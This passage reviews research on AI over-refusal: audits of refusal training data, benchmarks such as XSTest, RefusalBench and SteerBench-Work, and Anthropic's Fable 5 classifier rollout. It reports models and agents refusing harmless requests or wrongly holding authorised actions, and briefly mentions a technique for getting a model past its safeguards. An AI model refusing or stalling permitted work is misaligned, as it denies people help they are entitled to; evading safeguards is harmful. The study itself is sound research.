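Many other developers have trained models on Anthropic's 2022 dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked about 4,200 of the replies that the dataset labels as the less harmful choice. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model had declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to understand or answer, and 43.7% were harmful but not as bad as the alternative. Only one researcher judged each reply, so the exact shares are uncertain, but clearly a model trained on these preferences would often learn to act confused.

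The audit also tested what models learn from the dataset. The researchers trained three small, older models with little or no earlier safety training on the ordinary-help conversations alone and, separately, on the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound harmful and some prompts that are harmful. GPT-2 refused 0.1% of the harmless prompts after training on the ordinary-help conversations and 33.7% after training on the full dataset. Its refusal rate for harmful prompts rose from 0.1% to 61.2%.

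These figures probably overstate deliberate refusal. The researchers counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which would include "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking".

Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the attack conversations, while "old" and "young" were more common in the ordinary ones. The trained models' refusals broadly followed this pattern. When the researchers named different groups in otherwise identical harmless questions, GPT-2 refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about young people.

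Removing every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms reduced GPT-2's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 33.7% to 23.2%. But its refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%, so part of the change came from the model refusing less overall. One of the other two models did not improve on harmless prompts.

#### How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues measured how the number of safety examples affects refusals. They took questions from Anthropic's attack data, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained small models on the mixture.

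After training with 500 to 1,000 safety examples, the models gave far fewer harmful replies and performed as well as before on general tests. After training with 2,000, the main model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe with newer models and 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset. The two larger models resisted over 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful.

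Learning from surface wording can also let harmful requests through. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" gave weaker protection against harmful instructions, such as a command to write a guide to burglary. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's o3. It refused to give technical details about igniting a firework material when the prompt sounded slightly suspicious, but answered in full when a request for the same details read like an engineering problem.

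### Testing refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues directly tested whether harmless wording from harmful training prompts causes refusals. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful prompt, then write a harmless version that kept those events and changed as little as possible. To check the new prompt, they sent it back to GPT-4o and repeated the process if it did not answer.

One harmful prompt asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The harmless version asked how to get documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then reworded this at three levels, each further from the training prompt. At level 1, it changed only the phrasing. At level 2, it could drop one detail, and here it dropped "legally". At level 3, it could drop any number of details, and here it dropped the filing cabinet: "Discuss how to safely obtain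 documents from an office environment."

The table shows how often two models refused the harmless prompts before and after refusal training with α at 0.2. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything. The Llama 2 model already had safety training. Its new training examples put a few words of agreement before each refusal to make refusals harder to bypass.

| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
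|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Closest to the training prompt | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the wording became less similar to the training prompts, as the trigger explanation predicts. But Llama 2 also refused the reworded prompts less often before the new training, so rewording must have made some of them sound milder. Training raised its refusal rate by 45 to 50 percentage points for the first three kinds of prompt and by 29 points for level 3. On this measure, similarity to the training prompts made a clear difference only at level 3.

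Llama 3 also refused nearly half of the level 3 prompts, even though many no longer contained the specific objects and actions in the original.

When the researchers set α to 1, Llama 3 refused 96% to 100% of the prompts at every level. This result provides little evidence about triggers, because training without harmless examples does not penalize a model for refusing everything.

#### Matched and general harmless examples

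If triggers cause over-refusal, training on harmless examples that contain them should reduce it more than training on examples about other things. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched examples they made from the triggers with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They trained models to imitate example replies and also used reinforcement learning, with fixed rules that rewarded suitable responses.

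The results below are for the uncensored Llama 3 model. Koala contains everyday requests, OR-Bench contains difficult harmless prompts that sound harmful, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests.

| Training | Koala refused | School maths refused | OR-Bench refused | SORRY-Bench not refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Imitation, general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
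| Imitation, matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement, general examples | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement, matched examples | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The matched examples reduced refusals of harmless prompts in both kinds of training. With general examples, the model refused the difficult harmless prompts at least as often as the harmful ones, so it had not learned to tell them apart. With matched examples and imitation, it refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 59% of the difficult harmless ones. Llama 2 and an uncensored version of Qwen 2.5 showed a similar drop in refusals of harmless prompts on OR-Bench.

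The models also refused fewer harmful requests. With reinforcement learning, the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful prompts, it rose from 0.3% to 9.7%. A company worried about its model helping with weapons might not accept that increase, even for a large drop in needless refusals.

Matched examples also did not undo all the over-refusal the training caused. Most of the refusal rates in the paper are higher than they were before training, although the paper says the method brings them lower. On OR-Bench, for example, Llama 3 refused 16.8% of the prompts before training and 57% to 59% afterwards.

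The general examples may also have worked unusually badly in this experiment. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary questions and answers should not refuse 96% of school maths problems. Bianchi and colleagues used nearly as many examples from the same source, and their models kept answering general requests. Xue and colleagues may have given refusals too much weight. If so, matched examples would help less in a better-balanced training mix.

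A further test makes it less likely that closely matched examples worked better merely because there were fewer of them. The researchers instead trained Llama 3 on harmless examples made from the level 2 and level 3 rewordings. It then refused 54.6% of the Koala requests with the level 2 examples and 60.3% with the level 3 examples, about as many as with the general examples and far more than the 21.1% with closely matched ones. The original wording therefore seems to matter a great deal, although such a large increase is surprising because level 2 drops only one detail.

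All three models were small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useful answer that began with an apology counted as a refusal, and a useless reply without one counted as compliance. The models may therefore have given no real help with some of the harmful requests they were counted as answering.

### Similarity inside the model

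Refusals can also spread between prompts that have few words in common. Lu and colleagues explain this through the way that training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. To a first approximation:

change in refusals of prompt B after training on prompt A ∝ similarity of A and B

Two prompts count as similar here if adjusting the model's parameters to change its output on one also changes its output on the other. The researchers estimated this similarity for the first word of the reply, which largely determines whether a model refuses. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts.

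The harmful prompts and the harmless ones that sounded harmful were very similar from the start and stayed so throughout ordinary refusal training, so their chances of being refused rose together. Even a question about how hurricanes form had about a 10% chance of refusal during the early and middle parts of training. This suggests that a model can become more inclined to refuse ordinary requests before anyone notices the change in its replies.

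Xue and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 2's internal representations, the numbers that encode a prompt as the model processes it. They compared each everyday request in Koala with the triggers most similar to it, and the requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to their triggers than the ones it answered.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, studied where wrongly refused prompts fall in these representations. They gave each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 100 harmful prompts that it refused, 100 harmless ones that it answered, and 100 harmless ones that it refused. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, that accurately distinguished the harmful prompts from the answered harmless ones using the model's representations.

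The internal states for the wrongly refused prompts lay between those for harmless and harmful prompts and overlapped with the harmful ones, and the probes classified most of them as harmful. When the researchers translated the internal states into words, the wrongly refused prompts produced a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately", while each of the other groups produced mostly one or the other.

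This result fits the idea that the model represents these prompts as partly harmful, but the choice of training prompts allows another explanation. In the probes' training data, the model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, so the probes may have learned to detect a coming refusal instead of harm. If so, they would classify the wrongly refused prompts as harmful only because the model was about to refuse them. Including harmful prompts that the model answered would help distinguish the two explanations.

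### Training on reasons instead of refusal phrases

The replies in the training data also affect how far refusals spread. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the same 256 harmful prompts and changed only the replies. Most of the original replies combined a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a reason. They moved, removed or replaced the phrase, then trained models on the edited data and 1,024 ordinary examples.

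The table shows how often Llama 3.1 complied with harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar test called OKTest, and with harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

| Reply to harmful training prompts | XSTest | OKTest | Harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 4% |
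| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal phrase | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Removing the refusal phrase raised compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. The model still declined nearly all harmful requests by explaining that the act was illegal or dangerous. Its compliance with a second set of harmful prompts stayed at 2%, and it did about as well as before on four jailbreak tests.

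The "Thank you for asking!" result is the most informative because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet it did almost as much damage as a refusal phrase. A fixed opening fits every harmful prompt, so the model can lower its loss without learning how the prompts differ. A reason that names counterfeiting is hard to produce without processing that part of the request, which may be why such reasons worked best.

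Kim and Kim also checked which words in a prompt most affected the start of the reply. The model trained with refusal phrases depended mainly on a risky-sounding word in 48 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts, while the model trained only on reasons did so in none.

Another experiment comes closer to what a keyword rule might do. The harmful prompts contained the word "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each run, the researchers chose one of these words, added a refusal phrase to the replies to prompts containing it (about 51 examples), and left the other replies as plain reasons. They then tested the model on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

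Refusals rose for the chosen word in every run. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but in the other four runs it stayed between 88% and 90%. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal phrases were paired with "money", but it also fell to 42% when they were paired with a different word. The change for "kill" was only three prompts out of 50, so it could easily be chance.

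These experiments also used small models and little training data, so it is unclear how much a large company would gain from dropping refusal phrases. But the change needs no new prompts and did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

### From attack prompts to flagged conversations

The training objective works the same way wherever the harmful prompts come from. If confirmed stalking cases often include a request for an ex-partner's address, and the harmless examples rarely do, the model can learn to refuse a user who needs the address to serve custody papers. Refusal phrases should also have the same effect, because developers have to choose the wording of the replies in either case.

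Flagged conversations could produce stronger triggers than attack prompts do. Anthropic's workers could write about whatever they liked, but every conversation selected by a blocklist contains a listed term. Harmless examples taken only from unflagged traffic would lack these terms, as in the earlier example with slurs. Flagged conversations can also be much longer than the prompts in these experiments, which gives the model more harmless material to associate with refusing.

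Flagged conversations have one potential advantage. Those that reviewers clear are naturally occurring matched examples, because they contain the wording that caused the flag but the request is harmless. If developers paired them with good answers, they might serve the same purpose as the 248 examples that Xue and colleagues had to create.

Nobody appears to have tested this by training two otherwise identical assistants, one with flagged conversations and one without. The audit of Anthropic's dataset comes closest. It compared models trained with and without a large set of harmful conversations, but people had written those conversations as attacks.

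Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. One learned to refuse, and the other learned safe completions through a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unhelpful refusal gets a low reward. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The second version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. The experiment shows the effect of the training method, but not of the source of the training prompts.

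*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) also trained a chatbot on feedback from real use, in this case the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave to replies from Meta's BlenderBot 3. The study did not use these ratings to teach the bot which requests to refuse.

A direct test would need at least three versions of an assistant: one trained on flagged conversations, one on the same number of harmful prompts written for the purpose, and one on neither. Without the second version, any rise in refusals could come from having more refusal examples, as Bianchi and colleagues found with 2,000 examples. Researchers would then compare how often each version refuses requests from a random sample of ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that share wording with the flagged ones. Only the companies could run this test on their own flagged conversations.

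## How often current systems refuse harmless requests, and why

Measured rates of over-refusal vary widely, mainly because researchers test different requests. In a 2026 test, leading models refused between 0% and 92% of harmless biology tasks. Rates in everyday use are much lower. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes any real attempts at misuse.

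Anthropic's account shows that much of Fable 5's over-refusal was deliberate. The company wrote broad rules about what to block and set its classifiers to block doubtful cases. Biased training data may have added to the problem, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### Test prompts, real traffic and complaints

Most published refusal rates come from tests on harmless prompts that researchers designed to look harmful. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind. OR-Bench (2025) has 80,000, which a language model produced by writing harmful requests and turning them into harmless ones that sounded similar. Other models removed any that were still harmful. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

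The researchers put about 1,000 of the harmless prompts in a harder set because several large models had refused them. This selection makes refusal rates on the set high, much as a classifier tested only on items it had already flagged would appear to flag everything.

Even with an unselected set of such prompts, the refusal rate on the test is a poor measure of the rate in everyday use. Suppose one harmless request in 200 resembles the test prompts, and an assistant refuses 40% of those but only 0.1% of all other harmless requests. Its overall refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 0.3%, compared with 40% on the test. But the same assistant would refuse about 20% of harmless requests from a security engineer if half of them resembled the test prompts. To convert a test result into an everyday rate, a developer has to know how common such requests are among the assistant's users.

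A random sample of real traffic avoids this problem, but no assistant would refuse most of the requests in it, so developers often sample from one area instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test on cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, and the company measured how many of them each set of classifiers would block. The resulting rates describe only security work.

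In a related test, Anthropic used probes on the model's internal activity to sample conversations in which users looked for software vulnerabilities. If these probes resemble the ones that help decide what to block, the test has the same problem as one built from a classifier's own flags, and it overstates both the block rate and recall.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. Suppose every session contains 20 requests and the classifiers block at least one request in 5% of sessions. The share of all requests blocked is 0.25% if they block only one in each of those sessions, and 5% if they block all 20.

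Complaints can show what kinds of harmless work a system blocks, but not how often, because they leave out the users who had no trouble. Users also can't complain about restrictions they don't notice. For example, Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

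### Refusal rates on biology prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of task but named different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a more tightly regulated pathogen. The researchers call this last group "dual-use", meaning that the work has both legitimate and harmful applications. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, which any well-designed assistant should refuse.

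The table shows refusal rates for nine of the models. The last column is Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful | Youden's J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
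| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

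Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dual-use ones, so its high rate doesn't show that it was the most careful model. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by Youden's J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which already refused 100% of dual-use prompts.

Youden's J is also flawed, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. These prompts described legitimate research, so many scientists would want an answer. If the openly harmful prompts replace them in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and Nemotron 3 Super's from 0.06 to 0.89. Grok 4.20 still ranks first and Kimi K2.6 stays near the bottom, but the order of the models in between depends heavily on which prompts the researchers think a model should refuse.

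A refusal rate also doesn't count partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, but in another 64% of its replies it helped with part of the task and left out something substantial. Such a reply could be a sensible compromise or a poor answer for everyone, depending on what it omitted.

Claude's refusals seem to come largely from a filter outside the model. Every Claude refusal of an openly harmful prompt was a content-filter notice. When Weidener and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models changed by 27 to 87 points. The benchmark therefore compares models together with any filters their providers add, and a model might behave quite differently without those filters.

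There were only 47 harmless prompts, all about protein design, so these rates should not be read as rates for biology in general. A question about a blood test, for example, would probably have been refused far less often.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of biology and addresses what a model should refuse. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. Some of the 144 are close to the boundary, such as prompts about general or widely known facts on a risky subject. A model that refuses whenever it encounters an alarming word would do badly on these.

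Of the 398 prompts to refuse, 249 concern potentially catastrophic harm, and the researchers recommend refusing them for nearly everyone. The other 149 concern dual-use research, and a developer could let verified scientists have answers. More than a third of the "correct" refusals would therefore be over-refusals if the user were a verified virologist. A refusal rate can't account for this unless the test specifies who is asking.

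### When an AI agent should stop

An agent that acts on a user's behalf can also be too cautious, such as by refusing to send a payment that the right people have approved. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested this with 106 scenarios in which an agent is about to take an action, such as sending an email or changing production software. The model sees the evidence and must either proceed or hold. Proceeding is correct in 56 scenarios and holding in 50.

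Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the time and wrongly proceeded 1.0% of the time. Many of the scenarios came from real incidents. In 13 others, the researchers kept the outward features of an incident but changed the evidence so that the action was safe and authorized. The models were right 98.5% of the time on the real incidents and 63.8% of the time on the altered versions.

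One incident involved a government agency about to send 12,400 people debt notices based on an unlawful calculation. All 30 model configurations correctly held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent had one notice to send and signed checks confirmed it was lawful, but 24 of the 30 still held it. The models seem to have reacted more to the familiar subject than to the evidence, much as an assistant can learn to refuse harmless wording that appeared in harmful training prompts.

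The 28.1% rate of wrongful holds includes cases where the model asked for approval, which inconveniences a user much less than a flat refusal. The rate also depends on disputable labels. When the researchers replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters, wrongful holds rose to 41.1% and wrongful approvals fell to 0.36%. The models lean towards holding under either set of labels, but how strongly is uncertain. Because the researchers chose difficult scenarios, neither 28.1% nor 41.1% is an estimate of how often an agent would stop unnecessarily in an ordinary office.

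### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Fable 5 is the most thoroughly documented case of over-refusal in a product. When Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026, separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is when a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user was supposed to receive a notice. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

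Rates for individual users varied widely around that average. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, so a biologist might hardly have been able to use Fable 5 at work, while someone who used it to edit essays might never have seen a fallback.

Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, reported fallbacks in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. According to the software company Hyrax (2026), his report shows that the names of connected tools and words in the system prompt could trigger the classifier, regardless of the user's intent. This is a second-hand account of one user's experience. The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, combines such reports with Anthropic's figure, but the 5% covers every kind of trigger.

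The fallbacks also interfered with independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

#### Changes after launch

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier before restoring access on July 1. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

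In outside testing described in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a set of software engineering tasks, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If the flagged tasks were of average difficulty and nothing else had changed, the drop would mean that Opus 4.8 was now doing about half of the tasks Fable 5 used to do. The true share could be smaller if switching models partway through a task makes failure more likely. Mercor found almost no change on professional services tasks.

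In August, Anthropic made its biology classifier much narrower. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to another model fell by about 85% in testing. Users could now get answers about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

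Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In the tests on real traffic, its classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but still more than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a revised policy. Anthropic also began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Testing the explanations

Fable 5's false positives could come from the rules, the threshold, the training data or the model's own refusal training. These causes are harder to separate because Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways. In August, the company applied it to biology questions it had blocked on purpose. In the September system card, the term covered only blocked uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Under the second definition, a classifier that blocks every biology question has no false positives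 in biology if its developers intended it to block them all.

The evidence is strongest for *broad rules*. Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. With the August update, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks would no longer occur. If the new classifier misses no more misuse than the old one did, those 85 were requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. But the company changed the rules, the training data and the classifier together, so the figure does not show how much the rules alone contributed.

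The new July classifier also seems to reflect a decision about what to block. Anthropic says the technique Amazon reported gave access only to routine defensive security work. A classifier that learns to block this kind of work would probably block ordinary debugging too, even if all its training labels were correct.

RefusalBench provides weaker evidence that earlier Claude models followed broad rules. On prompts about harmless human proteins, the models refused 10% of those about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about designing enzymes. Weidener and colleagues suggest that refusals depended on how directly someone could apply the result, which a deliberate policy would explain better than a list of dangerous words. They did not test reworded prompts, so keywords could still have triggered the refusals.

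*Deliberate caution* is another well-documented cause. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A company can create this margin by lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking or by labelling borderline training examples as harmful, and Anthropic's description fits either method.

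Anthropic used synthetic data to train the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1, but the effect of that data on false positives is unknown. The company collected exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and added attacks generated by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. If the harmless examples included too few long coding sessions, the classifiers could have learned to treat length or heavy tool use as a sign of an attack. Outsiders cannot measure this because they cannot see the harmless examples in the training set.

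There is even less evidence for bias from flagged conversations. The rule-breaking exchanges could have been real flagged conversations or examples that someone wrote for the purpose. Under the launch terms, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promises not to train new Claude models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, which appears to leave room for training safety classifiers. That would give the company harmless examples from business use, but the terms don't establish that it uses the data this way.

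A classifier that followed its rules perfectly might have flagged the sessions Famulare reported, because his work concerns infectious disease and the launch classifier was supposed to catch nearly everything related to biology. His report therefore may not be a sign of biased data, although a classifier that responds to the name of a tool does resemble the one that treated "football" as abusive.

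Refusal training probably contributed little to Fable 5.1's over-refusal. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so most of the over-refusal that Fable users saw must have come from the classifiers. This does not hold for every model. In SteerBench-Work, the models themselves had to make a decision, and they were far too cautious.

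A company could separate deliberate caution from learned bias by checking how its classifier scored the harmless requests it blocked. If the threshold is low and the classifier is unbiased, most of these requests should score only slightly above it. A classifier that has learned a false association gives some harmless requests very high scores, and those requests will share a feature such as a tool name or a technical term. Anthropic has these scores, but outside researchers see only whether a request was blocked.

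### When over-refusal may be worth its cost

Anthropic argues that releasing Fable 5 early meant accepting false positives. The model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a skilled attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people whose work had nothing to do with biology.

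The fallback strengthens this argument. A user whose harmless question goes to a slightly weaker model loses much less than one who gets no answer, and when false alarms do less harm, the best threshold for flagging is lower. A wide safety margin may also protect against attacks, because someone who gets just past the classifier reaches requests that are probably harmless and needs a much better technique to reach dangerous ones.

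Refusals of harmless requests hit a few professions especially hard, including those in biology and medicine, which Anthropic considers the field where AI could do the most good. Automated research suffers most when it has no fallback, because a single refusal can stop the whole process. In that case, if a model refuses 5% of harmless steps at random, about 40% of ten-step projects will fail.

It is also unclear how much the extra false positives improve safety. Weidener and colleagues call the change in Claude Opus 4.7 a step backwards because the model refused more harmless prompts but no more dual-use ones. However, they did not test jailbreaks, where a wider safety margin should help most.

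Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per task and go back and try again whenever it was blocked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, although it blocked much less defensive coding. At least some of Fable 5's false positives therefore seem to have added little protection. This does not show that the cautious launch was a mistake, because Anthropic needed time to find out which false positives it could remove.

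In November 2026, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models, a delay it had avoided in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. If Anthropic uses the time to make its classifiers more precise, users of the next model may face fewer needless fallbacks, but they will have to wait longer for it.

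## Methods that correct for flagged training data

A company could avoid the biases of flagging by training only on randomly chosen conversations, but serious harm is too rare for this to be practical. At the 0.017% rate of hateful threats that Markov and colleagues found at OpenAI, finding 1,000 threats by random sampling would take about 5.9 million labels, or about 33,000 hours of work at 20 seconds per label.

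Selecting samples that are likely to be harmful greatly reduces the labeling needed to find harmful examples. In OpenAI's experiment, hateful threats made up 0.67% of the samples that active learning chose, so finding 1,000 of them would take about 150,000 labels. Companies therefore have good reason to keep using flagged data and to correct for how they collected it.

Language models have made labelling random samples cheaper, but they do not remove the problem. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's labelling model processes over a million items a day, so 5.9 million prompts would take about six days. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model would mark about 5,900 harmless prompts along with up to 1,000 real threats, and people could check them all. But the labelling model would then be a new flagging system, and the threats it failed to recognize would still be missing from the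 training data.

### Auditing unflagged conversations

A company can find out what flagging misses by drawing a random audit sample from all conversations, flagged or not. If reviewers already label every flagged conversation, the company only needs to sample the unflagged ones.

Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers label all 10,000 and find 600 harmful. They also label a random 5,000 of the other 990,000 and find two harmful. Each of these 5,000 stands for 198 unflagged conversations (990,000 / 5,000), so the two harmful ones imply that the system missed about 400.

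| | Conversations | Labelled | Found harmful | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 198 | 396 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 602 | – | 996 |

The general rule is to weight each labelled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated harmful conversations = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all conversations labelled harmful

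The company can now estimate that the base rate is about 0.1% and that its system's recall is about 60%. It could not have estimated either from the flagged conversations alone.

These estimates are very uncertain because they depend on two conversations. The 95% interval for the number of missed conversations runs from roughly 50 to 1,400, so the true recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful conversations in the sample, the company could not have ruled out about 600 missed ones.

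The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harmful conversations the audit finds. To estimate the number missed to within about 25%, the reviewers would need to find around 60 harmful conversations, which would take about 150,000 labels. The company could spread this work over several months and combine the results, as long as the kinds of misuse and the flagging system did not change much.

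Rarer harms are even harder to estimate. At OpenAI's rate, a million conversations would include about 170 hateful threats. If the system caught half of them, it would miss 85. An audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations would find none of those about two times out of three, which would give an estimate of zero missed threats. If the audit found one, the estimate would be 198.

#### Training on the weighted sample

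The company can use the same weights in training, so that each audited conversation counts 198 times as much as a flagged one. The 4,998 harmless conversations then represent ordinary traffic in the right proportion. For example, history homework that contains a slur gets the right weight whether or not a keyword rule flagged it. The share of harmful examples also matches the true base rate, so the classifier's scores no longer need the odds correction described earlier.

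The harmful examples are a bigger problem because the two missed conversations carry about 40% of their total weight. A classifier could learn the quirks of those two users as if they were typical of all undetected abuse. A company might do better to limit the weights, or to use the audit only to choose thresholds and compare classifiers. It could also search its unflagged traffic for conversations similar to the two it found and label those.

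Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes. If reviewers wrongly marked just 0.1% of the harmless conversations in the sample as harmful, the sample would contain five false cases alongside the two real ones, and the estimate of missed harm would rise from about 400 to about 1,400. A second reviewer could check all seven in a few minutes. Finding harm that the first reviewer overlooked would take much longer, since it could be in any of the other conversations.

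### How Pinterest measures rare violations

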